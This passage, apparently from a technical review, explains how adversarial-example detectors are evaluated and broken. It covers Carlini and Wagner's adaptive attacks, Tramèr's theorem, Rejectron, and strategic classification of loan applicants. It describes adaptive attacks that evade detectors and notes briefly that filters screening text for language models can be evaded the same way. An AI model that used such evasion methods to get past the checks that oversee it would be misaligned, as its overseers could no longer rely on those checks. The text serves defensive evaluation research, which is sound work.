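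| Density of similar images in the last hidden layer | Worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated it on MNIST; distortion rose to 3.81 |
| Disagreement among randomised versions of the classifier | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring before classification | Removed 80% of low-confidence attacks | Defeated it with no extra distortion |

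Several detectors failed even against the unaware adversary, mainly because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. The network that examines inner layers, for instance, had caught 99 percent of examples from simpler attacks. Attack strength also helps explain why results for the extra class differed. Grosse and colleagues had also computed attacks directly against the defended classifier, but with weaker search methods.

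Hiding the detector's settings helped little. When the adversary trained a substitute classifier on separate data and attacked that, 98 percent of the attacks also worked on the classifier with the extra class. The average distortion was only 4 percent higher than for the same kind of attack on an undefended classifier.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Some apparent differences came from the dataset. Adversarial digits showed unusual activity in the minor principal components because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always black, and the attacks had lightened them slightly. An attack could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

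The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 for a reason similar to the lender's problem. In 80 percent of cases, the altered image received a higher likelihood than the original, whereas the detector's design relied on adversarial images lying in sparse regions.

The detector based on randomised versions of the classifier was the most resistant. On CIFAR-10 it forced the adversary to use about five times as much distortion, although people still could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed for this detector failed, with 60 percent of the examples still caught. Their second attack, which used a better-chosen objective, succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have appeared fairly secure.

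### Why tests on fixed attacks overstate detection

A fixed attack generates inputs without taking the detector into account, so its detection rate shows how often those inputs have the property the detector measures. An adaptive adversary can choose among all the inputs that would produce the desired decision, and needs only one that lacks the property. A detector can therefore catch nearly every input from a fixed attack even when each one has a similar alternative that would get the same decision and be missed.

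*GPromptShield* (2026) describes the same weakness in defences for graphs, which are datasets of linked records. Many of these defences look for properties that distinguish false links from real ones, and an adversary can defeat them by choosing false links that match real ones on those properties. One proposed response is to train a detector on generated false links instead of specifying the properties by hand. This resembles Grosse and colleagues' extra class, so it needs testing against an adversary who targets the trained detector.

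A good evaluation counts an attack as successful only if the classifier makes the wrong decision and the detector doesn't flag the input. *TriScore* (2026) reports how often attacks succeed in this sense against an out-of-distribution detector, which looks for inputs unlike the classifier's training data. The detector's cutoff flags 5 percent of honest images. The attacker could adjust how much weight to put on avoiding the detector relative to fooling the classifier. The table shows the percentage of inputs that did both, for each of four image classifiers.

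| Classifier | Attack ignores the detector | Best balance tested | Heaviest weight on avoiding the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 14.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 86.5 | 20.2 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 99.3 | 21.6 |

Swin-T looks the safest of the four when the attack ignores the detector, but it is the least safe when the attacker finds the right balance. Testing only the two extremes would have given a success rate of about 20 percent for an attack that can succeed 99 percent of the time. *TriScore* therefore does not claim that its detector withstands an attacker who knows about it. The same altered images also evaded several standard detectors at least 99 percent of the time, though the attack had not targeted them.

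Carlini and Wagner recommend using the strongest known attacks, showing that attacks designed for the detector fail, and testing on more than one dataset. They also ask researchers to report the detection rate together with the false alarm rate, preferably at 1 percent false alarms, because overall accuracy can hide how often a detector wrongly flags honest people. Finally, they want researchers to release their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

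Even a careful evaluation gives only a lower limit on what an adversary can do. Evaluators can prove that a detector is vulnerable by finding an attack that succeeds, but if they find none, they may not have searched well enough. Evaluations are therefore more informative when they report how much each attack was allowed to change the input and how the success rate varies with that amount. For a lender or Medicare, the equivalent of the amount of change would be the cost of the manipulation.

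### Does avoiding the detector weaken the attack?

A detector that adversaries can evade still reduces harm if evading it forces them to use less damaging attacks. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Frederickson, Moore and colleagues, 2018) studied this trade-off for poisoning, where the adversary inserts false records into the training data. The attacks targeted LASSO, which selects useful features and fits a linear rule to them.

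The researchers started with an existing attack designed to do as much damage as possible. On datasets of spam, credit applications and congressional votes, they mixed two false records from this attack with 40 legitimate ones. The isolation forest, the one-class support vector machine and a simple distance rule all gave the false records the highest anomaly scores. The researchers then changed the attack so that false records had to stay close to real ones. In nearly all cases, the false records no longer had the highest scores, and many scored far lower.

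The modified attack also did less damage. On artificial data with 50 honest records, a single unrestricted false record reduced the classifier's accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 percent. When the defender removed records too far from their neighbours, accuracy fell only to about 94 percent, even when the adversary kept the false record just inside the limit. The detector prevented about three quarters of the loss of accuracy. A strict limit and one five times looser gave nearly the same protection, so the defender did not need to reject many unusual but honest records.

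Whether this result extends to other settings depends on how large a change the attack needs. Frederickson and colleagues expect the trade-off to hold for other models that are hard to influence with small changes, because an effective attack on such a model has to stand out. They contrast these with deep neural networks, where small changes are often enough. Carlini and Wagner's results fit this account. On MNIST, the density detector nearly doubled the distortion required, enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the detector made the attack harder to construct, but even a fivefold increase in distortion left the changes invisible to people.

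People and organisations give up profit to avoid an anomaly detector only if their profitable inputs are also unusual. If Medicare checks acute stroke codes that appear only on a single doctor's record, an insurer that stops submitting them loses the money they bring in. The insurer can avoid an anomaly detector without losing the money from false vascular disease codes, because those codes look ordinary.

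*TriScore* also reports that the attack usually failed when it put too much weight on avoiding the detector. But an adversary can choose the weight that works best, so a detector's protection is how much it reduces harm under that choice. With the best weight, the attack still succeeded against TriScore's detector on 86 to 99 percent of inputs.

### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent research tries to make detectors resistant to manipulation. An adversary can attack an out-of-distribution detector by making a strange input look familiar or a familiar one look strange. The second kind of attack can cause so many false alarms that the operator stops trusting the detector. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier findings that attacks on familiar and unfamiliar images both reduce accuracy considerably. It proposes a form of adversarial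 training, in which the model learns from manipulated images as well as ordinary ones.

Another approach adds random noise to several copies of the input and combines their scores, so that a small, carefully chosen change has less influence. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) tests a method of this kind against attackers who know the model, at a range of attack strengths. More noise improves accuracy under attack but reduces it on unaltered images, a tradeoff much like the one the lender faced when lowering the Mahalanobis cutoff.

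Protection can still be low in absolute terms. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector that learns what normal objects look like from a few images and then looks for defects. The researchers attacked every part of it, including its random steps, changing each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Under this attack, the detector's AUROC was 67.1, 62.5 and 55.4 percent on three datasets, where guessing gives 50 percent.

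The paper treats these results as evidence that the defence holds up, since an attack could push the detector's AUROC much lower without it. But a detector with these results would be of little use for screening. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that flags 5 percent of normal inputs would catch about 15 percent of anomalies at an AUROC of 67.1 percent, and about 7 percent at 55.4 percent. On one of the datasets, the specially designed attack was slightly weaker than a standard one, so evaluators should report the worst result from several attacks.

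Researchers are also building detectors for models that process images and text together. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its detector's cutoff using clean images, aiming for 2 percent false alarms, then tests the detector on other datasets and on attack methods that were not used to select its features. These tests are more demanding than reusing the original attack, and they check for the failure that Grosse and colleagues found when they switched attacks. But a detector that catches unfamiliar attacks may still miss one designed to evade it, and the same is true of filters that screen text for language models.

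The test set also contains equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Where manipulation is rare, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the alerts.

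## What theory says about detecting adversarial inputs

A proof can establish that a detector is secure, which tests alone can't, because it covers every change the adversary is allowed to make. A proof can also relate detection to a problem whose difficulty researchers understand better. Tramèr (2022) did this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showing that detecting adversarial inputs is almost as hard as labelling them correctly if computing time doesn't matter. Most researchers had considered labelling them much harder.

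### Counting failures

The comparison starts with a limit, e, on how far the adversary can move an input. For an image, e might limit the change in each pixel's brightness, and for a loan application it might limit the change in the credit score. A classifier's robust risk at distance e is the share of cases in which at least one input within e of the original gets the wrong label. The original is itself within e, so robust risk includes mistakes on unaltered inputs.

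In this theory, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input instead of labeling it. If a lender's detector rejects a loan application, for example, the lender would send it to a person for review instead of denying the loan. Robust risk with detection is the share of cases in which the detector misclassifies or rejects the clean input, or assigns a wrong label to some permitted alteration of it. Rejecting an altered input doesn't count as a failure, but rejecting a clean one does, because otherwise a detector could get a perfect result by rejecting everything.

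The lender who approves credit scores of 0 or more shows the difference. Suppose an adversary can move any score by up to 1 point in either direction. A qualified applicant then needs a true score of at least 1 to be sure of approval, and only half of them score that high, because 1 is their average. By the same reasoning, the adversary can get half of the unqualified applicants approved, so the robust risk is 50 percent.

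Now suppose the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, declines those below −0.5 and reviews the rest. If an adversary lowers a qualified applicant from 0.6 to −0.4, the application goes to review, so the lender avoids a wrong decision. The robust risk with detection is 30.9 percent, which is the sum of the 24.2 percent of honest applicants who land in the review band and the 6.7 percent who get the wrong decision even without an adversary.

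A lender with no review band has exactly the same risk, 30.9 percent, when the adversary can move scores by only 0.5.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr proved that a detector always implies a classifier of this kind. Given any detector, he constructs a classifier whose robust risk at distance e/2 is no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at distance e. It handles each input in three steps:

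1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches everything within e/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that label.
3. If there is no such input, it guesses at random.

Suppose the detector succeeds on a clean input x, meaning that it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within e of x. The adversary replaces x with x̂, which is at most e/2 away.

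If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within e of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because the detector accepts x itself, which is within e/2 of x̂. The search might stop at a different accepted input, x′, but x′ is within e/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within e/2 of x, so x′ is within e of x and also has the right label. The classifier is therefore right in every case where the detector is.

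Suppose an adversary lowers a qualified applicant's score from 0.6 to 0.2, which is in the review band. The constructed classifier searches from −0.3 to 0.7, finds that scores of 0.5 and above get approval, and approves the loan.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that the receiver can detect and correct transmission errors. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes." If one or two digits flip, the receiver sees a mixed string and detects the error. If only one digit flips, the receiver can also correct it, since 010 is one flip from 000 but two from 111. In the theorem, clean inputs correspond to valid messages, and the search for a nearby accepted input corresponds to the correction.

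Conversely, Tramèr builds a detector that withstands changes of e from a classifier that withstands changes of e/2. The detector runs the classifier and rejects the input if any other input within e/2 of it gets a different label. It also rejects clean inputs close to the boundary between two labels, so it is less accurate on clean data than the original classifier. For the lender's threshold of 0 and e/2 = 0.5, this construction produces the same review band as before.

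Tramèr states the reverse result for any distance, but his proof uses a point halfway between the original input and the altered one. Such points exist for credit scores and pixel values, but may not exist for records that change in whole steps. Suppose two honest records differ by a single diagnosis code and need different labels. A classifier can label both correctly, and no adversary can make half of that change. But an adversary who can change one code can make the first record identical to the second, and no detector can then tell them apart.

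### Why an impractical classifier matters

Searching the values near a credit score is easy, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values and the detector is usually a neural network. Searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts is therefore an intractable optimisation problem, which makes the constructed classifier impractical.

Tramèr uses this construction to judge claims about detectors. It takes the detector as it is and needs no additional training data. If a detector really withstands large changes to its inputs, the same data must also be enough to build an unusually robust classifier, at least if there is no limit on the computing time for running that classifier.

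That would be surprising only if existing classifiers are fragile for some reason other than a lack of computing time. Tramèr gives some evidence that they are. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an artificial task with normally distributed data, a more robust classifier needs more data no matter how much computation is available. Adversarial training can also reach 100 percent robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images used for training, and the failures occur on new images. Debenedetti et al. later found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves standard training.

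However, Tramèr leaves the question open and cites artificial tasks on which computing time matters. On such a task, a fast detector might exist even if no fast robust classifier does.

### Fourteen published detectors

For 14 published detectors, Tramèr compared the accuracy that each claimed at distance e with the accuracy of a leading robust classifier at distance e/2. Accuracy here means 100 percent minus the robust risk. Some papers reported only separate error rates, so he added them to get an upper limit:

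robust risk with detection ≤ false alarm rate + missed attack rate + ordinary error rate

Raghuram and colleagues reported error rates of 20, 19 and 5 percent for their CIFAR-10 detector against changes of size 4. These add up to 44 percent, so their claim implied that a classifier could be at least 56 percent accurate against changes of size 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10 percent against changes of that size.

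The table shows some of the other comparisons. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. Some papers measured the total change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and others measured the largest change to any one colour value.

| Images | Permitted change, e | Detector's claimed accuracy at e | Classifier's accuracy at e/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 in total | at least 99% | 72% |
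| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 in total | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 in total | at least 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per value | at least 7% | 5% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, at least one claim implied a classifier better than the one used for comparison. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That description fits Miller and colleagues' claim of 75 percent at 2.9, since the best classifier reached only 30 percent at 1.45. But a few of the margins are under 10 percentage points.

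Raghuram and colleagues also reported results on MNIST for changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. This claim was impossible, because an adversary allowed to make changes that large could often substitute a picture of another digit.

Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, though some of the researchers may not have meant to claim that much. But later studies broke many of the detectors with stronger attacks, and his comparison would have given an early warning of this.

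The classifiers in the comparison date from 2019 to 2021, and the one for CIFAR-10 used no external training data. The margins therefore show how implausible the claims were at the time, and anyone judging a new detector would need to compare it with the best current classifier. Better classifiers would narrow the old margins without making the old detectors more secure.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because they come with a proof that no permitted change can cause an error on a given input. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues was 39 percent accurate against changes of up to 4/255 and 33 percent accurate at 8/255. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues was 37 percent accurate at 8/255 and 32 percent accurate at 16/255. The detector withstood changes twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. Tramèr cautions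 that unlimited computation would clearly help with certification, because one could check every nearby input.

### When manipulation costs are not distances

The proof relies on two properties of distance. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the adversary can get from x to x̂, a search starting from x̂ can reach x. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. The money or effort needed to manipulate an input may have neither property.

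Suppose applicants can easily leave out their credit history but can't invent one. A lender could withstand these omissions perfectly with a detector that declines to label applications without a history and labels the rest correctly. A classifier that has to label every application can't do this, because a qualified and an unqualified applicant who both leave out their histories may submit identical forms, which would get the same label.

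Detection can be much easier than classification when changes are one-way, as omissions are. If omission were a true distance, two applicants who were each e/2 from the blank form would be at most e from each other, so one could imitate the other and the detector would fail along with the classifier.

The triangle inequality fails when one large change has a higher manipulation cost than two small changes that add up to it. An applicant might overstate income by $5,000 at little risk, but overstating it by $10,000 would trigger a check. Tramèr gives the example of adversarial patches, where the attacker can alter one connected area of an image. A small patch is enough to alter either of two opposite corners, but a single patch that alters both would have to cover most of the image.

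Robust risk also doesn't account for people's incentives. For example, it counts as an error the case where a qualified applicant hides a good record and is denied a loan, even though no applicant has a reason to do that. Strategic classification includes these incentives in its model.

### Detection and mitigation

A defender who can't tell which inputs are adversarial might still answer them correctly. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines two kinds of defence, each as a three-round exchange between parties with limited resources. The defender trains a model and shows it to the attacker, the attacker sends a batch of inputs, and the defender responds.

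In defence by detection, the defender keeps the model's answers and flags inputs that look like an attack. In defence by mitigation, the defender can also compute new answers after seeing the inputs, using additional data or computing time. Either defence has to satisfy three conditions:

- **Correctness:** the trained model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- **Completeness:** the defence does little harm when the inputs are ordinary.
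- **Soundness:** no attacker within the resource limits can get many wrong answers past the defence.

For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that attacks can be detected whenever they can be mitigated, and vice versa. A defender who can detect attacks can keep the model's answers and use the same flags, which satisfies the definition of mitigation. A defender who can mitigate attacks can detect them by privately computing the mitigated labels and comparing them with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the two sets of labels disagree often and the mitigated ones are mostly right, the model must be making mistakes. For example, a lender that could decide every application correctly could compare those decisions with its classifier's to find the applications that had fooled it.

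This argument does not hold for generative tasks, in which an input can have many correct answers, such as different translations of a sentence. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is provably impossible. Their proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, including encryption that allows computation on data without decrypting it.

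Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, describe a related task that makes the mechanism easier to follow. Each input records the state of a long computation whose steps must be done one after another. An input's level is the number of steps completed. A correct answer to an input at level ℓ is a state of the same computation at least √ℓ steps later. For an input at level 10,000, the answer must be at level 10,100 or higher. Half of the ordinary inputs are encrypted so that the defender can't see their level.

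The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker starts with an easy input and encrypts it with a key that it holds.
2. It gives the input to its copy of the model, decrypts the answer and checks it.
3. If the answer is correct, it encrypts the answer again and uses it as the next input.
4. The level keeps rising until a correct answer would take more sequential work than the model's training allowed. The model then makes a mistake, and the attacker sends the defender the encrypted input that caused it.

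The defender can't distinguish this from an ordinary encrypted input, so it has no basis for flagging it. But it can still answer correctly, because the input contains the state of the computation, and the defender can advance that state by the required number of steps without decrypting it. Ignoring smaller factors, this takes roughly the square root of the number of training steps, so if training took a million steps, mitigation would take about a thousand. Gluch and colleagues prove a similar result for data, where a defender who trained on K examples needs only about √K more examples to mitigate.

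The proof shows that detection and mitigation are not always equivalent, but because the task is artificial, it doesn't show that they differ for real language models. The proof also qualifies Tramèr's doubts about computation, since extra computation after the input arrives provably improves robustness on this task. However, his theorem concerns classification and small changes, while this task is generative and allows arbitrary inputs.

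Experimental evidence is mixed on whether extra computation improves robustness. Gluch and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues, who found that reasoning models became more robust to many attacks, with some exceptions, when they computed for longer. They also cite Croce and colleagues, who tested defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed defences once attackers adapted.

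Some classification tasks allow neither defence. In one example from Gluch and colleagues, each input contains a public encryption key, a visible digit that is 0 or 1, and a second digit encrypted with that key. The correct label is the encrypted digit. In ordinary data the two digits always match, so a classifier can learn to read the visible one. If an attacker chooses both digits at random, the defender does no better than guessing and would have to break the encryption to notice the attack. A false diagnosis code poses a similar problem if nothing else in the record depends on whether the code is true.

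In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Gluch et al. prove that every learnable classification task has either a successful defence or a single attack that works against all defenders, provided the winning side has roughly the square of its opponents' resources. They also show that a defence against all attackers exists for a large class of tasks, those with bounded VC dimension.

### Withholding a decision

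The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of points that rules in the family can label in every possible way. Rules that approve every credit score above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can approve the lower of two scores and decline the higher. Rules that approve only the scores within a single interval have a VC dimension of 2.

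Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, developed a defence for such families that doesn't assume a limit on how far an adversary can move an input. It uses a selective classifier, which may leave some inputs unlabelled, and chooses which inputs to reject after examining a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs. They argue that both features are necessary. A classifier that must label everything will make mistakes on inputs unlike its training data. If it decides what to reject without seeing the batch, an adversary who finds a single error can submit the same input repeatedly.

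Suppose investigators know that fraudulent payments fall within a single range of amounts, but not which one. They have 1,000 past payments, all legitimate. The fraudulent range could lie in any gap between two past amounts, so a new payment in a gap could be legitimate or fraudulent. Rejecting every payment that falls in a gap would reject nearly all legitimate ones.

The investigators can count how many of a batch of 1,000 new payments fall in each gap. They reject all payments in any gap that contains more than 10 and label the rest legitimate. The fraudulent range contains no past payment, so it fits inside one gap, and the investigators accept at most 10 fraudulent payments. They also reject few honest payments, because if the new payments follow the same distribution as the old ones, only about one gap in 2,000 will contain more than 10 by chance.

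The nearest-neighbour detector with k = 5 missed false records that were clustered together, because each one made the others look normal. Here the clustering makes the fraud easier to detect, because the investigators compare the batch with separate data that they know to be genuine.

### What the batch guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to any family of rules with a known VC dimension d. Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with labelled training data and an equally large batch of unlabelled test inputs:

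1. It trains a rule, h, on the labelled data.
2. It looks for another rule in the family that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, not counting inputs it has already rejected.
3. It rejects every input on which the two rules disagree.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no such rule remains, which takes at most 1/ε rounds.

The proof assumes that the true rule belongs to the family. The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. The algorithm therefore cannot stop while h still mislabels more than a share ε of the batch. Rejectron never rejects a training input, and unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution, so with enough data it rejects few of them.

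For n training inputs and n test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ when

ε = √[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

At most a fraction ε of the batch then gets a wrong label, and Rejectron would reject at most a fraction ε of the original inputs. This is true even if the adversary knows the algorithm, the training data and h, and replaces the whole batch. For a single threshold (d = 1), 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 1 percent, ε is about 5.4 percent. With d = 10, it rises to about 17 percent. Reducing ε to 1 percent with a single threshold would take about 400,000 inputs of each kind.

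This guarantee requires a larger sample than ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training distribution. The error shrinks with the square root of d/n, rather than roughly in proportion to d/n, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better for all families. The algorithm may also reject any number of altered inputs. If an adversary altered the whole batch, the algorithm could reject everything, which would prevent errors but leave every input unclassified.

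A second algorithm, URejectron, uses no labels and looks for pairs of rules that agree on the training data but disagree on many test inputs. It works with any separately trained classifier but may reject more inputs than necessary. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters. In one trial, they filled the test batch with repeated copies of letters that the classifier got wrong, and in another they added capital letters. The simplest version of URejectron achieved high accuracy and rejected mostly the repeated letters or the capitals.

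Medicare receives a year's diagnoses before it sets the following year's payments, so it has a batch to examine. A lender that has to answer immediately could run the algorithm at the end of each day and review the applications the algorithm would have rejected. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections may fall unevenly on groups that are missing from the training data. In such cases, they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

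### Which input the label belongs to

A more serious obstacle for lenders and Medicare is the assumption that the true rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. It holds for an image filter because the label depends on the submitted picture, and an explicit picture with a coloured rectangle over part of it is still explicit. But when an unqualified applicant inflates a credit score to 0, the label depends on the original score. A submitted score of 0 then goes with a different repayment rate than it did in the training data, and Rejectron's guarantee doesn't cover that change. Tramèr's definitions do, because under them, an altered input keeps the original's label.

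Even without misreporting, qualified and unqualified applicants have overlapping scores, so every threshold misclassifies some applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule has an error rate of η, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below some constant times √η. The lender's best threshold has an error rate of 15.9 percent, so √η is about 0.40, and the guarantee would be weak unless the constant were small.

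*Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) describes a way to classify a batch of test inputs when the correct label is that of the original, unaltered input. The adversary can alter both training and test inputs, but only within a known set of permitted changes. The learner looks for a rule that fits the training labels and gives each submitted test input the same label as every original that could have produced it. The true original is one of these, so the rule gives it the same label as the submitted input, even though the learner never sees it.

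The basic guarantee holds only if such a rule exists. If applicants can raise their scores by up to 1 point, a submitted score of 0 could have come from any true score between −1 and 0, so a suitable threshold can't lie inside that range. Every other submitted score also rules out the 1-point range below it. With 1,000 applicants spread across the scale, these ranges overlap and leave no useful place for a threshold.

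## Strategic classification: predicting manipulation from incentives

Loan applicants change their inputs only when they expect to gain from it. A lender who knows what applicants want and what it takes for them to raise their scores can predict who will do so and by how much, and can set the threshold accordingly.

### From spam filters to a general model

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied this reasoning to spam. Its filter weighted each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email, then added up the weights. A spammer could lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate email. In one experiment, the spammer gained 20 points for getting an email past the filter and lost 1 point for each added word. The spammer therefore looked for the fewest additions that would work, and gave up if more than 20 were needed.

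The researchers then built a filter that reverses this calculation. For each email, it identifies which spam emails the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. In a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before tampering. After the spammer added words, it missed all 481, while the new filter missed 93. The new filter also raised no false alarms, compared with two for the ordinary filter, because a spammer would rarely send an obvious spam email unaltered. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam emails and the new one missed 164.

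These results overstate how well the new filter would perform in practice, because it knew the spammer's costs and exact method, and the spammer assumed that the filter would not adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding version, the two sides never reached a stable outcome. The spammer switched to new words, the filter learned to discount them, and the abandoned words became useful again.

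That cycle arises when each side reacts only to the other's last move. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) instead models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the filter's designer moves first and takes the spammer's reply into account. Hardt and colleagues kept this order of moves but applied it to agents who are not necessarily the decision-maker's enemies. For instance, a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. Hardt and colleagues also looked for guarantees about new agents, whereas Brückner and Scheffer had defined their solution in terms of the training sample.

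### The game and the best response

The game has two moves:

1. The decision-maker publishes a classifier f, where f(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts the input y and 0 if it rejects it.
2. Each agent has a true input x and submits an input y, which may be the same as x. Changing x to y has a manipulation cost of c(x, y).

The decision-maker wants the decision on y to match the correct label for x. Changing the input never changes the label, so this version of the game covers gaming but not genuine change. If acceptance is worth g to the agent, the best response is

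Δ(x) = the y that maximises g · f(y) − c(x, y)

An agent only has to compare its true input, which costs nothing to submit, with the lowest-cost input that the classifier accepts. If the classifier would reject the true input, the agent switches to the accepted one when that costs less than g, and otherwise changes nothing. If the classifier already accepts the true input, the agent has no reason to change it.

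For each classifier it could publish, the decision-maker predicts what every agent would submit and how many mistakes the classifier would make. It then publishes the one with the fewest mistakes. Hardt and colleagues call the best accuracy this procedure can achieve the strategic maximum. The calculation assumes that agents know the classifier and that the decision-maker knows their gains and costs.

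### The lender's best threshold

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant, raising a submitted score costs 1 per unit, and the approval threshold is 0. An applicant with a score of −0.3 can reach the threshold at a cost of 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. An applicant at −1.2 would have to spend 1.2, which is more than the loan is worth. Applicants therefore raise their scores by at most 1 unit, and never past the threshold.

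If the lender keeps the threshold at 0, everyone with a true score of −1 or more gets a loan. This includes half of the unqualified applicants, because −1 is their average. The lender now rejects only 2.3 percent of qualified applicants, but the overall error rate rises from 15.9 to 26.1 percent.

The lender can bring the error rate back to 15.9 percent by raising the threshold to 1. Applicants then find it worthwhile to reach the threshold only if their true scores are at least 0, so the same people get loans as when everyone reported honestly. No other threshold does better, since 0 was already the best cutoff for true scores.

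But the 34.1 percent of qualified applicants with true scores between 0 and 1 must now pay to be accepted. They spend 0.46 on average, nearly half of what the loan is worth.

### A spike at the threshold

With the threshold at 0, the 23.9 percent of applicants whose true scores lie between −1 and 0 all submit exactly 0. Each submission looks typical to an anomaly detector, but together they form a conspicuous spike. If the lender rounds scores to two decimal places, about 240 in 1,000 applicants score 0.00, compared with about 2 in 1,000 if everyone were honest. Nobody submits a score between −1 and 0, so the distribution also has a gap just below the spike.

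The game also predicts how this pattern changes with the rule. If the lender raises the threshold from 0 to 1, the spike moves to 1 and stays the same size, but its makeup changes from about 72 percent unqualified applicants to about 72 percent qualified ones. An anomaly score computed from last year's applications does not predict either change.

Rejecting everyone who scores exactly 0 would not help for long, because applicants would submit 0.01 instead at almost the same cost. The spike is more useful as evidence that gaming is going on. Economists look for such evidence with a density test, and Justin McCrary published a well-known version in 2008. It has three steps:

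1. Count the scores in narrow bins, with the threshold on the border between two bins.
2. Fit one smooth curve to the counts below the threshold and another to the counts above it.
3. Extend both curves to the threshold and compare their heights there, f⁻ from below and f⁺ from above, using θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻.

Where the lender puts the threshold doesn't affect honest scores, so if nobody manipulates, scores should be about as common just above it as just below it, and θ should be close to 0. A value large relative to its standard error suggests that people are moving across the threshold. The test doesn't require reference data from honest applicants.

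Even a simple count can reveal fairly rare manipulation. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and 2 percent of those with true scores between −1 and 0, about 48 people, instead submit scores between 0 and 0.1. If everyone reported honestly, the lender would expect about 242 scores between −0.1 and 0 and the same number between 0 and 0.1. With the manipulation, it would expect about 237 and 290, respectively. Chance alone would produce such a large surplus above the threshold only about 1 percent of the time. But the count does not show which of the 290 applicants are the 48 manipulators.

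The pattern is less sharp when manipulation costs differ between applicants. Suppose the most that applicants are willing to raise their scores is spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, instead of being 1 for everyone. The spike is almost as large, at 22.9 percent of applicants, but the gap below the threshold is no longer empty because applicants with high costs remain in it. The gap now fades out gradually towards −2.

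Noise can hide the pattern more thoroughly. Suppose applicants aim for a score of exactly 0, but measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5 then shifts everyone's score. The spike spreads into a smooth hump only about 30 percent higher than the honest density at 0, with no jump at the threshold for a density test to detect. To recognise the hump, the lender would need to know the shape of the honest distribution, so it would need reference data after all.

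A spike also can't show how people reached the threshold. Applicants who paid off a debt to get to 0 would cluster there too, even though their change was genuine. Some decisions have no threshold. For example, Medicare's payment to an insurer rises with each added condition category, so the game does not predict a spike at any particular risk score.

### Separable costs

The lender's problem is easy to solve because there is only one feature. With several features, an agent can win acceptance in many ways, and the decision-maker has to predict which is cheapest. Hardt and colleagues showed that the problem stays manageable when costs are separable, meaning that they have the form

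c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

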